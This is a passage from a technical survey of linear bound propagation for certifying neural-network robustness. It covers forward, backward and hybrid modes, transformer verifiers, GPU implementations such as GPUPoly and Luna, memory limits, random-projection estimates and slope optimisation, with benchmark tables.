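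With the tight strategy, the hybrids help on this network, but only by about 0.1 percentage points. Lyu and colleagues attribute the small gain to dead neurons, for which IBP already uses the exact line. The gain was larger with leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small slope, here 0.01, instead of setting them to 0. On an IBP-trained CIFAR-10 network with leaky ReLUs, CROWN-LBP reduced the verified error at radius 2/255 from 52.02% to 47.26%. Part of the difference is probably that a leaky unit's output still depends on x when its input is negative, and linear functions can track this dependence while intervals cannot.

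### Backward passes that stop early

In Relaxed-CROWN-v, the shortened backward pass described earlier supplies both the pre-activation bounds and the final bound.

In the ten-layer example with 3,072 inputs, an intermediate setting of v = 2 takes about 31.6 billion multiplications for one side of the bounds, compared with 24.6 billion for the forward pass and 52.7 billion for the full backward method. Each layer needs one extra product of two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, however deep the network is.

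Memory use falls less than running time because, even with v = 2, a pass can need a coefficient matrix between two wide hidden layers, as the full method does. Convolutional networks are an exception if the implementation skips zero coefficients. In the earlier example with 65,536 neurons per layer, a neuron depends on at most 5 · 5 · 64 = 1,600 neurons two layers down, so more than 97% of its coefficients are zero.

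A fixed v puts the cut at the same distance everywhere, regardless of which layers are there. In some architectures, backward propagation through particular layers takes a lot of computation, and it makes more sense to cut at those layers.

### Why transformers need a different cut

A transformer processes a sequence, such as a sentence, and holds one vector for each position. Most of its operations treat each position separately, but self-attention combines them. Self-attention computes a query, a key and a value from the vector at each position. The dot product of the query at position i with the key at position j gives a score. Softmax turns the scores for position i into positive weights that add up to 1. The output at i is the weighted sum of all the values, so it depends on every input position.

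In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) developed the first verifier for these networks. They studied sentiment classifiers and let a word's embedding, the vector that represents it, move within an ℓ₁, ℓ₂ or ℓ∞ ball of radius ε. The certified radius is the largest ε for which the method proves that the label stays the same. For an ℓₚ ball, concretization subtracts ε‖c‖_q instead of ε‖c‖₁, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

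Attention multiplies quantities that both vary, so lines no longer suffice and the relaxation needs planes. For x in [lₓ, uₓ] and y in [l_y, u_y], the products (x − lₓ)(y − l_y) and (x − lₓ)(u_y − y) can't be negative. Expanding them gives the lower bound on a product from the section on branches, and a matching upper bound:

l_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓl_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y·x + lₓ·y − lₓu_y.

Shi and colleagues prove that no other planes leave a smaller average gap to xy over the rectangle.

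The method splits the softmax into an exponential, a sum, a reciprocal and a multiplication. The exponential is convex, so its upper line joins the two endpoints and its lower line is a tangent. The reciprocal of the sum has a finite upper bound only if the lower bound on the sum is positive. A tangent at the point d stays positive on the whole interval if d < l + 1, where l is the lower end of the interval, so the method sets d to the midpoint of the interval or l + 0.99, whichever is smaller.

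These relaxations work in either direction. For a transformer with m sub-layers and n positions, a backward pass needs a coefficient matrix for each pair of positions in each pair of sub-layers, or O(m²n²) matrices. A forward pass needs only O(mn) matrices, because it relates each position of each sub-layer directly to the perturbed words.

Shi and colleagues combine the two as follows:

1. Between attention layers, the method uses backward passes. These operations don't mix positions, so each pass stays within a single position.
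2. At an attention layer, it takes the queries, keys and values as linear functions of the perturbed embeddings and carries these functions forward through the scores, the softmax and the weighted sum.
3. A backward pass that starts further up stops at the nearest attention layer below it and inserts the stored functions.

This reduces the count to O(m²n). The estimate is high for a deep transformer, because no pass goes back beyond the nearest attention layer. If the number of sub-layers between attention layers is fixed, the count grows only linearly in m.

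The saving also depends on how many words can change. Each forward matrix has one column for every entry of every perturbed embedding. If all n words could change, the matrices would be n times as wide as when only one can, and the forward part would again need storage proportional to n².

### How much precision the transformer hybrid loses

Shi and colleagues compared their hybrid with versions that use a single mode throughout. The table gives the average certified radius for one perturbed word, with computation time in brackets. Yelp contains business reviews, and SST contains sentences from film reviews.

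| Data and norm | Forward | Backward | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp, ℓ₁ | 2.173 (12.6 s) | 3.737 (141.4 s) | 3.729 (24.0 s) |
| Yelp, ℓ₂ | 0.599 (12.4 s) | 0.947 (140.4 s) | 0.946 (26.0 s) |
| Yelp, ℓ∞ | 0.084 (12.6 s) | 0.136 (143.9 s) | 0.136 (26.4 s) |
| SST, ℓ₁ | 1.592 (13.7 s) | 1.961 (177.6 s) | 1.961 (26.5 s) |
| SST, ℓ₂ | 0.366 (12.6 s) | 0.439 (178.8 s) | 0.439 (24.3 s) |
| SST, ℓ∞ | 0.050 (14.6 s) | 0.061 (181.3 s) | 0.061 (24.3 s) |

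The hybrid was five to eight times faster than the backward version, and its average radius was at most about 0.2% smaller. The forward version was twice as fast as the hybrid, but its radius was smaller than the backward version's by 37% on Yelp with ℓ₂ perturbations and by 17% on SST.

Almost all the useful cancellation in these models therefore seems to happen between attention layers, where the hybrid still works backwards. Shi and colleagues also attribute the backward pass's advantage to cancellation.

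To make the backward version feasible to run in this comparison, Shi and colleagues cut the hidden sizes by 75%, to 64 in the attention layers and 128 in the feed-forward layers, and perturbed only one word. The result does not show that the loss would stay as small in a deep model with many attention layers.

Their main experiments used larger models with up to three layers, and here the bounds loosened quickly with depth. For comparison, they replaced a word by every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the distance to the nearest one that changed the label. No correct certified radius can exceed this distance. The averages for Yelp with ℓ₂ perturbations of one word are:

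| Layers | IBP radius | Hybrid radius | Distance to a word that changes the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00031 | 0.483 | 1.005 |
| 2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.149 | 1.103 |
| 3 | 7.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.072 | 1.090 |

The hybrid's radius falls from 48% of the upper limit to 7%. IBP's radius shrinks by a factor of several hundred or more with each layer, so intervals would give poor pre-activation bounds for these models. The averages come from only ten sentences of at most 32 words. With two perturbed words and sentences of at most 16 words, the hybrid's average radius was 0.290 for one layer and 0.035 for three.

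Shi and colleagues also changed the architecture by removing the division from layer normalization, which normally subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. When the entries can lie on either side of the mean, the lower bound on the standard deviation can come close to zero, and dividing by it makes the upper bound on the result very large. On the one-layer Yelp model, removing the division raised the certified ℓ₂ radius from 0.019 to 0.483, while accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.5%. They did not attempt large pre-trained models such as BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

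### What later transformer verifiers use

Bonaert and colleagues (2021) built a forward method on zonotopes. According to Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification*, it is considerably faster than backward propagation but does not verify more. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) presents ARC-Tran, a verifier for transformers in which each position depends on all earlier ones. ARC-Tran rewrites the attention layer as a two-layer recurrent network that reads the sequence one position at a time and carries a state forward, so it does not have to track every pair of positions separately.

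Two papers from 2026 keep linear bounds and improve the planes for products. Both start from the fact that a second pair of planes has the same average gap as the pair above. If x and y both lie in [−1, 1], the lower planes are −x − y − 1 and x + y − 1. At (1, 1), where xy = 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second is exact. At (−1, −1), the reverse is true. The better plane therefore depends on which inputs might violate the property, and a rule based only on the average gap can't distinguish them.

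Huang and colleagues use any weighted average of the two planes, which is also a valid bound with the same average gap. They derive a second family of bounds from a convex quadratic lower bound whose average gap to xy is one third smaller than that of the planes. The backward pass can't use this curved bound directly, but every plane tangent to it is a valid lower bound on xy. They derive upper bounds the same way. An optimiser adjusts the weights or tangent points to tighten the final bound. Their method works backwards from each layer to the input, with no forward pass through attention. They report that it verified 85% of the cases that existing methods could not.

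*Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (Liu, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives the same weighted averages differently, by relaxing a ReLU. The larger of two lower planes P₁ and P₂ equals P₁ + ReLU(P₂ − P₁). Replacing the ReLU with its linear lower bound of slope α gives (1 − α)P₁ + αP₂. Setting α = 0 gives Shi and colleagues' plane.

Liu and colleagues built their tool, BuFFeT, on Shi and colleagues' library CrownBaF, whose name presumably stands for "backward and forward", and used CrownBaF as the baseline. One version of BuFFeT chooses α = 0 or 1 by a simple area rule, and the other optimises α by gradient descent. They tested ten models with up to six layers, including TinyBERT, a compact pre-trained model with four layers. The average times for SST show what each version costs:

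| Model | CrownBaF | Area rule | Optimised α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.77 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 101.72 s |
| 6 layers | 11.38 s | 12.57 s | 973.50 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.30 s | 5.27 s | 281.07 s |

Gains were largest with six layers, where the area rule gave a certified radius up to 1.8 times the baseline's and optimised α gave one up to 3.6 times the baseline's. With one layer there was little difference. The area rule sometimes did worse than the baseline, and optimised α did worse in one of the 1,400 tasks. Each optimisation step takes roughly as long as one run of the baseline, so a faster underlying method allows more steps in the same time.

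Some familiar limits remain. Liu and colleagues perturbed one word at a time and left the variance out of layer normalization. They also point out that a ball around an embedding may contain few real words, so a certified radius gives little information about robustness to synonym replacement unless the region is chosen with synonyms in mind.

Better planes for products still leave looseness from other sources, such as the softmax relaxation. On a three-layer model with a fixed radius, optimising α raised the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter softmax relaxation raised it by 1.18%, and using both raised it by 1.61%.

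Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, argues that all linear bound propagation methods lose precision because they relax one operation at a time. Each relaxation allows for the worst error of its operation, and the errors add up as if a single input could cause all of them at once. Ataei shows that this loss remains for any choice of slopes. He instead bounds a whole attention head in one optimisation problem that keeps the queries, keys and values linked.

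On all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small, this gave tighter bounds than both CROWN and its version with optimised slopes, typically by a factor of 4 to 20. These results are not directly comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, who measured certified radii for whole models rather than bounds on single heads. Still, the choice between forward and backward seems to matter much less in attention than the choice of relaxation. Ataei traces the difficulty to the product of query and key. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find the exact worst case in polynomial time when each word's vector varies within a box or an ellipsoid. If the query also varies, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with two words.

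## How can the full backward method be made affordable without loosening its bounds?

Hybrids save computation by accepting looser pre-activation bounds. But the full backward method does a lot of work that has no effect on its result. It bounds neurons whose ReLU relaxation is already exact, and in convolutional networks it multiplies coefficients that are always zero. An implementation can skip this work and still return the same bounds, or very nearly the same.

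### Skipping stable neurons

If an interval pass shows that a neuron is stable, the backward pass for its layer doesn't need a row for that neuron, because a tighter interval wouldn't change its line.

On the small network, IBP already shows that the second neuron of layer 2 is stable, so the pass for this layer needs one row instead of two.

Skipping rows saves time and memory. If only h of the n neurons in each layer are unstable, the coefficient matrix has h rows instead of n, and the number of multiplications falls in the same proportion. In the ten-layer example with 3,072 inputs, the full backward method takes 52.7 billion multiplications for one side of the bounds. If half the neurons in each layer were stable, it would take about 26 billion, plus about 22 million for the interval pass that finds the stable neurons.

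*Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* applies this idea in GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors. GPUPoly first runs IBP through the whole network. At each ReLU layer, it copies the rows of the unstable neurons into a smaller matrix and runs the backward pass on that matrix. It then restarts the interval pass from the improved bounds, which can reveal more stable neurons in later layers. It also concretizes periodically during the backward pass and drops a row as soon as its neuron turns out to be stable.

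Dropping rows leaves gaps in the matrix, which GPUPoly closes in parallel. It marks each row 1 if it is still needed and 0 otherwise. Each remaining row's new position, counting from 0, is the sum of the marks above it. With the marks 1, 0, 1, 1, the first, third and fourth rows move to positions 0, 1 and 2.

The paper says that GPUPoly returns the same result as the original algorithm. This is certainly true of bounds concretized only at the input, because the lines don't change. But DeepPoly also keeps the best candidate from earlier steps, and those candidates use the skipped neurons' stored intervals, which may be wider than before. Slightly looser bounds therefore seem possible in principle. Skipping can also tighten the bounds. With CROWN's adaptive slopes, the backward pass made the second neuron of layer 2 look unstable, and an initial interval pass prevents this.

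Skipping stable neurons saves little when most neurons are unstable. On the ordinarily trained network where Lyu and colleagues found more than 95% of neurons unstable, the full backward method would still have to do at least 95% of its work. The additional interval passes take little computation by comparison, so trying to skip neurons does no harm, but it doesn't make the full backward method practical for such a network.

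### Windows in convolutional networks

In a convolutional network, each neuron's row has nonzero coefficients only in a window of earlier neurons, which grows with every convolution that the backward pass crosses. Let f be the width of the filter in the next convolution that the pass crosses and s its stride, the number of positions the filter moves at a time. GPUPoly computes the window's width after j convolutions from

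W₀ = 1 and Wⱼ₊₁ = (Wⱼ − 1)s + f.

If the layer has C channels, the neuron's row has at most Wⱼ²C nonzero coefficients. With 3 × 3 filters and a stride of 1, the widths are 3, 5, 7 and so on. The table extends the earlier memory example to a deeper stack of layers, each with 64 channels of 32 × 32 neurons. The last column gives the single-precision memory needed for one coefficient matrix covering all 65,536 neurons of a layer:

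| Convolutions crossed | Window | Coefficients per neuron | Share of the layer | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 3 | 576 | 0.9% | 0.15 GB |
| 2 | 5 × 5 | 1,600 | 2.4% | 0.42 GB |
| 5 | 11 × 11 | 7,744 | 12% | 2.0 GB |
| 10 | 21 × 21 | 28,224 | 43% | 7.4 GB |
| 16 | whole layer | 65,536 | 100% | 17.2 GB |

These are upper limits, because a window near the edge of the image is partly cut off. Computation falls in the same proportion as memory, since each coefficient in the window is multiplied by the same number of filter weights.

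The saving shrinks with depth because the window eventually covers the whole layer. In this example, a pass that starts at the third layer handles almost no unnecessary coefficients if it uses windows, while one that starts at the twentieth handles full rows in its last few steps. With larger filters, the window covers the whole layer in fewer steps. A fully connected layer has no windows, since each neuron depends on every neuron below.

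An implementation benefits from the zeros only if it stores the remaining coefficients in a form that the hardware handles well. The earlier CPU version of DeepPoly stored each nonzero coefficient with the index of its neuron, which suits graphics processors poorly. GPUPoly stores a small dense block for each row and calculates where the block belongs from the neuron's position and the strides. The processor can then multiply dense blocks, much as it does in an ordinary matrix product. GPUPoly follows the two branches of a residual block separately. The branches' windows can differ in size, so it aligns them before adding the coefficients where the branches meet.

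### Processing rows in chunks

The rows of a coefficient matrix don't affect one another during a backward pass. So if the matrix is too large for memory, the implementation can process one group of rows, keep only their final bounds, and reuse the space for the next group.

Splitting the 17.2 GB matrix in the table into chunks of 4,096 rows gives 16 chunks of about 1.1 GB each. Chunking lowers peak memory without changing the bounds or the number of multiplications, whereas skipping stable neurons and using windows reduce both memory and computation. Running time can rise slightly, because every chunk has to read the weights again and a very small chunk leaves part of the processor idle.

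When a matrix does not fit on the GPU, GPUPoly processes it in chunks. Its matrices need more memory partly because it guards against rounding errors by replacing each coefficient with a small interval that contains every value rounding could produce. These intervals double the memory and more than double the number of operations.

### What GPUPoly achieved

The GPUPoly paper, presented at the MLSys conference in 2021, compared it with CROWN-IBP on an Nvidia V100 with 16 GB of memory. Both tools tried to verify the images that each network classified correctly. Some of the networks had ordinary training. Others had learned from the examples of an attack algorithm called PGD, or from guaranteed bounds, using either DiffAI or CROWN-IBP itself. Times are medians per image:

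| Network and training | Radius | Images | Verified by CROWN-IBP | Verified by GPUPoly | Time, CROWN-IBP | Time, GPUPoly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 6 × 500, ordinary | 8/255 | 9,844 | 0 | 7,291 | 130 µs | 9.06 ms |
| MNIST, ConvSuper, ordinary | 8/255 | 9,901 | 0 | 8,885 | 300 µs | 266 ms |
| MNIST, ConvBig, DiffAI | 0.3 | 9,703 | 5,312 | 8,809 | 220 µs | 537 µs |
| MNIST, IBP_large_0.4, CROWN-IBP | 0.3 | 9,820 | 9,332 | 9,338 | 190 µs | 2.92 ms |
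| MNIST, IBP_large_0.2, CROWN-IBP | 0.258 | 9,895 | 4,071 | 7,122 | 190 µs | 9.04 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, PGD | 1/500 | 823 | 0 | 648 | 60 s | 397 s |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet18, DiffAI | 8/255 | 372 | 138 | 268 | 26 s | 16.9 ms |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet34, DiffAI | 8/255 | 356 | 126 | 229 | 59 s | 34.5 ms |

CROWN-IBP verified no images on the ordinarily trained networks, because its intervals get very wide after a few layers. GPUPoly verified 74% of the images on the fully connected network but took about 70 times as long.

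On IBP_large_0.4, the two methods differ by only six images. Training with CROWN-IBP adjusts the weights until this bound is tight, so backward passes for the hidden layers can improve it only a little. The difference was also small on two CIFAR-10 networks trained this way. GPUPoly verified 5,588 images on the first and 3,298 on the second, compared with 5,450 and 3,289 for the other method.

The exception is IBP_large_0.2, where full backward bounds helped a great deal. If the number in its name is the training radius, the test used larger perturbations than those for which training had tightened the intervals. The near tie therefore seems to depend on the test radius as well as the training method.

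The ResNet34 has about 967,000 neurons, and a median of 34.5 ms for a network of this size was remarkable at the time. This speed depended heavily on DiffAI training, which leaves few unstable neurons. With ResNet18, GPUPoly took more than 20,000 times as long on the PGD-trained network as on the DiffAI-trained one of the same size, even though the perturbation was about 16 times smaller. The medians also don't reflect the slowest cases. On provably robust networks, the analysis finishes early for most images but can take orders of magnitude longer for the few others. DiffAI training also reduced accuracy, and the ResNet34 classified only 356 of the 1,000 test images correctly.

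The CROWN-IBP times for the residual networks aren't a fair measure of the method's speed. Its published code did not support such networks, so the paper used its own implementation, without batching or other optimisations. This implementation should be as precise as the original but is slower.

GPUPoly has the same precision as the CPU version of DeepPoly, but was roughly 900 to 1,900 times faster on three ordinarily trained networks and about 22,000 to 68,000 times faster on three DiffAI-trained networks. The CPU version runs every backward pass to the end, so early stopping probably accounts for most of the difference between these two ranges.

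### Luna and auto_LiRPA

Current tools use the same savings. LeCates and Wu published Luna in March 2026 as a C++ alternative to auto_LiRPA. Luna runs IBP first and then decides for each hidden layer whether a backward pass is worthwhile. It keeps the intervals in any of three cases:

1. Every operation below the layer carries a flag that marks intervals as sufficient. LeCates and Wu give affine layers as an example.
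2. The layer is linear and receives the network's input directly.
3. None of the layer's neurons is unstable.

Otherwise Luna starts a backward pass and applies the result only to the unstable neurons.

The second and third rules leave the relaxation lines unchanged. The first is riskier than LeCates and Wu suggest, because intervals are not always exact after several affine layers. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives an example in which two inputs range over [−1, 1], one layer computes x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂, and the next adds the results. The sum is 2x₁, which lies in [−2, 2], but IBP gives [−4, 4]. If the flags cover such a chain, Luna's bounds remain valid but may be looser than necessary. This should rarely matter, because most networks have an activation function between layers that mix neurons.

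LeCates and Wu tested Luna on 11 of the 16 regular benchmarks from the 2025 verification competition. Both tools optimised their lower slopes for 20 steps, with a time limit of 300 seconds. On a CPU, Luna finished 1,974 of 2,004 cases and auto_LiRPA finished 1,887. On an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory, both finished every case. The table gives the average width of the output intervals in the GPU test and the average times for five of the benchmarks:

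| Benchmark | Width, Luna | Width, auto_LiRPA | CPU time, Luna | CPU time, auto_LiRPA | GPU time, Luna | GPU time, auto_LiRPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 863.74 | 879.27 | 1.41 s | 6.19 s | 3.94 s | 13.06 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.23 | 4.23 | 44.88 s | 136.59 s | 13.32 s | 25.37 s |
| CORA | 12,073.44 | 12,067.99 | 8.37 s | 9.53 s | 5.25 s | 11.93 s |
| SafeNLP | 18.82 | 18.82 | 0.47 s | 5.10 s | 2.27 s | 8.38 s |
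| TLLVerifyBench | 293.12 | 303.24 | 18.63 s | 45.03 s | 14.45 s | 21.22 s |

On the GPU, Luna's intervals were narrower on six of the 11 benchmarks, equal on four and slightly wider on one. Its average time was lower on all 11.

Much of the speed difference between Luna and auto_LiRPA is start-up time. On tiny networks, auto_LiRPA took about 4.8 seconds in total, mostly to load Python and PyTorch, while Luna took 0.53. The benchmark times seem to include this delay, because the gap on SafeNLP is almost the same. Subtracting it from the CPU times for CORA leaves about 7.8 seconds for Luna and 4.7 for auto_LiRPA, which makes auto_LiRPA faster. Luna's advantage on CIFAR-100 is too large for start-up time to explain. On the CPU, auto_LiRPA timed out on every case with the larger of the two networks, while Luna finished most of them.

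The differences in width probably have little to do with skipping. Luna also optimises the slopes it uses for hidden layers, whereas auto_LiRPA's *Bound Options* lists fixed intermediate bounds as the default during optimisation. The test therefore doesn't measure how much time Luna's three rules save.

auto_LiRPA has its own versions of the savings, and the α,β-CROWN verifier exposes them as settings. MathWorks' *networkVerificationOptions*, the 2026 documentation of a MATLAB interface to the verifier, lists three that matter here:

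- **Sparse intermediate bounds**, which restrict the hidden-layer passes to unstable neurons, are on by default.
- **The convolution mode** is "patches" by default, which stores windows of coefficients. The alternative, "matrix", is slower but supports more architectures.
- **The CROWN batch size** limits how much a backward pass processes at once. The page prints the default as 109, which is evidently 10⁹ with a lost superscript. At that value the limit has practically no effect, so a user who runs out of memory has to lower it.

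### Where memory still runs out

The A100 results show that an 80 GB card can handle many current benchmarks, including networks with up to 67 million parameters. Wide fully connected networks remain difficult because they have no windows. Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured auto_LiRPA's memory use on Nvidia A40 cards, which have 48 GB each. They ran CROWN on one card, then on two cards that each stored half the weights:

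| Network | Peak on one card | Peak per card on two |
|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB |
| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB |

Doubling the width of the four-layer network multiplied its peak memory use by 3.9. If the eight-layer network's memory use grows at the same rate, a version with 8,192 neurons per layer would need about 65 GB, more than one of these cards has. That network would have about 65,000 neurons, far fewer than the residual networks that GPUPoly handled.

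These figures are also much higher than the size of the matrices would suggest. In the eight-layer network, the weights take up at most 0.54 GB in total, and one coefficient matrix between two hidden layers takes up 67 MB. Yet auto_LiRPA was using 9.7 GB before it started computing bounds. Vorobyov and Ilyushin attribute this partly to buffers the library creates while building the computational graph. For fully connected networks, the implementation may therefore be a more immediate limit than the algorithm.

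The two-card version uses fully sharded data parallelism, a technique from the training of large models. Each card stores half of every weight matrix. Just before the pass reaches a layer, the cards exchange their halves so that both have the full matrix, which they delete afterwards. The arithmetic doesn't change, and the bounds agreed exactly in all eight tests. Storing half the weights can save at most 0.27 GB on the eight-layer network, but the measured peak memory fell by 6.5 GB, so most of the reduction must come from buffers that the two-card version doesn't create.

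Vorobyov and Ilyushin also tried tensor parallelism, which splits the coefficient matrices as well as the weights. On a network with one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, it reduced peak memory from 26.8 GB to 13.5 GB per card. In deeper networks, their implementation avoids extra communication by using IBP for the hidden neurons between two split layers, which makes it a hybrid with looser bounds. On an MNIST network labelled 256×6, the output bounds changed by as much as 792.

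When a verifier optimises slopes or splits a problem into many pieces, the slopes can fill the memory. Every backward pass can have its own slope for each unstable neuron, and the verifier stores a copy for each piece it processes at once. For the 256×6 network, the weights take up about 1.5 MB, but peak memory use reached 1.5 GB with batches of 4,096 pieces. For a CIFAR-100 residual network, the weights take up 95 MB and the slopes more than 4 GB. Splitting the weights over two cards saved no memory in either case. auto_LiRPA can let all neurons of a layer share one set of slopes when it optimises their bounds, which saves memory but makes the bounds slightly looser.

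### Random projections

*Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reduces the work much further but replaces the exact bound with an estimate. It starts from Wong and Kolter's method, which uses parallel lines and slope matrices Gₖ. Concretization needs only the sum of absolute values in each row of Gₖ, so the paper uses random numbers to estimate these sums without computing the matrix.

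The estimate uses the Cauchy distribution, which is symmetric around zero and often produces very large values. Suppose R₁, R₂, … are independent standard Cauchy numbers and g is a row of Gₖ. Then

g₁R₁ + g₂R₂ + …

has the same distribution as ‖g‖₁ times a single standard Cauchy number. The absolute value of a standard Cauchy number has a median of 1, so the median absolute value of the sum is exactly ‖g‖₁. For g = (2, 1), for example, half of all draws of 2R₁ + R₂ have an absolute value below 3.

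The method draws q random input vectors and runs them forward through the linearised network. At layer k, each neuron has q results, and the median of their absolute values estimates the norm of that neuron's row. This takes q forward runs instead of one per input dimension.

The bounds also contain the relaxation errors of earlier neurons. As before, cⱼ is the gap between the two lines of neuron j, and bⱼ is the coefficient of its activation. The sum that the upper bound needs can be split into two parts:

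Σⱼ cⱼ · max(0, bⱼ) = ½(Σⱼ cⱼ|bⱼ| + Σⱼ cⱼbⱼ).

The method computes the second part exactly with one ordinary vector and estimates the first part with q Cauchy vectors scaled by the gaps cⱼ. It starts these q + 1 vectors at every hidden layer, where the exact calculation would start one for each unstable neuron.

In the ten-layer example with 3,072 inputs and q = 50, this takes about 2.4 billion multiplications, compared with 52.7 billion for the full backward method. Wong and colleagues describe the cost as linear in the number of hidden units. More precisely, the number of random vectors per layer no longer depends on the layer's width. But the algorithm still sends separate vectors from every layer through all later ones, so at a fixed width its cost grows with the square of depth. The method also uses less memory because it never stores the full slope matrices.

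Because the norms are estimated, the final bounds are not guaranteed to hold for the network. For large q, the standard error of a norm estimated with q vectors is about π/(2√q) of its true value, or roughly 22% with 50 vectors and 50% with 10. About half the estimates are too low, so the resulting intervals can be too narrow and a neuron may look stable when it isn't.

Training can tolerate such errors because it needs a useful direction for changing the weights, not a proof. Wong and colleagues therefore use the estimate during training and compute the exact bound at test time, when they don't need to store gradients. On a small MNIST network at radius 0.1, exact training gave a verified error of 4.48%, and training with 50 random vectors gave 4.99%. Training with 10 vectors gave a comparable error, took less than a minute per epoch on a GTX 1080 Ti and used under 700 MB of memory.

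The method also made it possible to train larger networks, including a CIFAR-10 residual network with 107,496 hidden units that took 28 minutes per epoch. Wong and colleagues describe another estimator, whose bounds hold with high probability, for users who want some assurance without the exact calculation.

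## Which mode suits slope optimisation and branch and bound?

If a verifier's first bound fails to prove a property, the verifier usually tries again, either with better slopes for the lower lines or by splitting the problem into smaller ones. One query can then need thousands of bounds, and the total computation depends mostly on which part the verifier repeats. In the ten-layer network with 3,072 inputs, computing lower and upper bounds for all the hidden neurons takes about as much computation as 9,500 network evaluations (9,500r). With the same amount of computation, a verifier can run the final backward pass for one class difference 9,500 times.

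### Tuning the slopes

The usual rules pick the slope α of an unstable neuron's lower line from l and u alone, without regard to the final bound. The method α-CROWN, which Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Fast and Complete*, treats the slopes as parameters and repeats four steps:

1. Run the backward pass with the current slopes and concretize.
2. Compute the derivative of the bound with respect to each slope by automatic differentiation.
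3. Move each slope a little in the direction that tightens the bound.
4. Clip any slope that has left the range from 0 to 1.

Every setting of the slopes gives a valid bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. Xu and colleagues take 100 steps on the original problem.

On the small network, the lower bound on the output depends on only one slope, the slope of the second neuron in layer 1. Slope 0 gives −42 and slope 1 gives −66. With the pre-activation bounds fixed, slope α gives a bound of −42 + 16.5α up to α = 7/88 and −38.5 − 27.5α above that. The best slope is therefore 7/88, or about 0.08, which gives −40.69.

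When the pre-activation bounds l and u are fixed, the best slopes give the same value as a linear program that allows each activation to lie anywhere between max(0, y) and the upper line. No choice of slopes can improve on this value unless l and u are tightened.

But l and u also depend on slopes. The first neuron of layer 2 has the interval [−36, 28]. Its upper bound is 28 − 12α for α up to 7/24, where α is again the slope for the second neuron of layer 1. Setting α to 7/24 reduces the upper bound to 24.5, which lowers the neuron's upper line. Retuning the slopes in the final pass then gives a lower bound of −36.75, much closer to the true minimum of −33. A linear program cannot make this improvement, because treating l and u as variables would make the program nonlinear.

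Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, report results that show how much each kind of tuning contributes. They tested 200 images per network. The linear program in the table uses CROWN's pre-activation bounds, so its result is the most that tuning the final bound alone could achieve:

| Network | CROWN | Linear program | Slopes tuned for all bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, CNN-A-Adv | 1.0% (0.1 s) | 3.5% (22 s) | 14.0% (2.7 s) |
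| CIFAR-10, CNN-B-Adv | 21.5% (0.5 s) | 21.5% (941 s) | 21.5% (5.5 s) |
| CIFAR-10, CNN-A-Mix | 23.5% (0.4 s) | 24.0% (119 s) | 25.0% (2.3 s) |

On the MNIST network, most of the gain came from the hidden layers. On the six CIFAR-10 networks in the full comparison, tuning the hidden bounds added at most one percentage point to what the linear program verified, but was still far faster.

### How many slopes?

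In the small network, the hidden bound needs a slope of 0.29 and the final bound needs one of 0.07. If both have to share a slope, the best lower bound on the output is −39.69 instead of −36.75. Separate slopes for every bound would be ideal, but their number grows quickly. The table counts them for the ten-layer example, assuming that all 9,000 hidden neurons are unstable:

| Slopes | Growth with depth m and width n | Number in the example |
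|---|---|---|
| One set for the final bound only | O(mn) | 9,000 |
| One set shared by all bounds | O(mn) | 9,000 |
| One set for each bounded layer | O(m²n) | 81,000 |
| One set for each bounded neuron | O(m²n²) | 72 million |

The last two rows allow separate slopes for the lower and upper bounds of hidden neurons. According to Wang and colleagues, α-CROWN originally shared one set of slopes among all bounds. They use one set per layer, because a set per neuron would give too many slopes to optimise efficiently. On the small network, a set per layer already gives −36.75.

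The 72 million slopes take up 288 MB in single precision. Adam, the optimiser that Wang and colleagues use, stores two more numbers per slope, and the gradient adds a third, bringing the total to 1.15 GB. This is manageable for one problem, but a batch of 1,024 would need more than a terabyte. With one set of slopes per layer, the same batch needs about 1.3 GB.

Running time is a stronger reason to keep the hidden bounds fixed. A hundred steps on the final bound take 100r plus the time for the gradients. If every step also recomputes the hidden bounds, the total is about 950,000r plus the gradients. Memory use also rises, because differentiating a pass normally requires its coefficient matrices, which an ordinary pass can discard as it goes. By default, auto_LiRPA keeps intermediate bounds fixed, which avoids the extra time and memory.

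### Tuning slopes in forward mode

auto_LiRPA also offers a forward mode with optimised bounds, which its documentation describes as similar to α-CROWN but lists without measurements. Since a forward pass uses the same lower function of a neuron for every later neuron, each neuron has a single slope that has to suit all later bounds. The number of slopes is O(mn), and each step updates every pre-activation bound as well as the final one.

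One step takes as long as a forward pass, so the method suits networks with few inputs. In the ten-layer network with 5 inputs, a step takes about 10r for both sides of the bounds, plus the gradient. A step of α-CROWN that recomputes all hidden bounds takes about 7,000r. With 3,072 inputs, the forward step takes about 4,400r, and tuning only the final backward pass is much faster.

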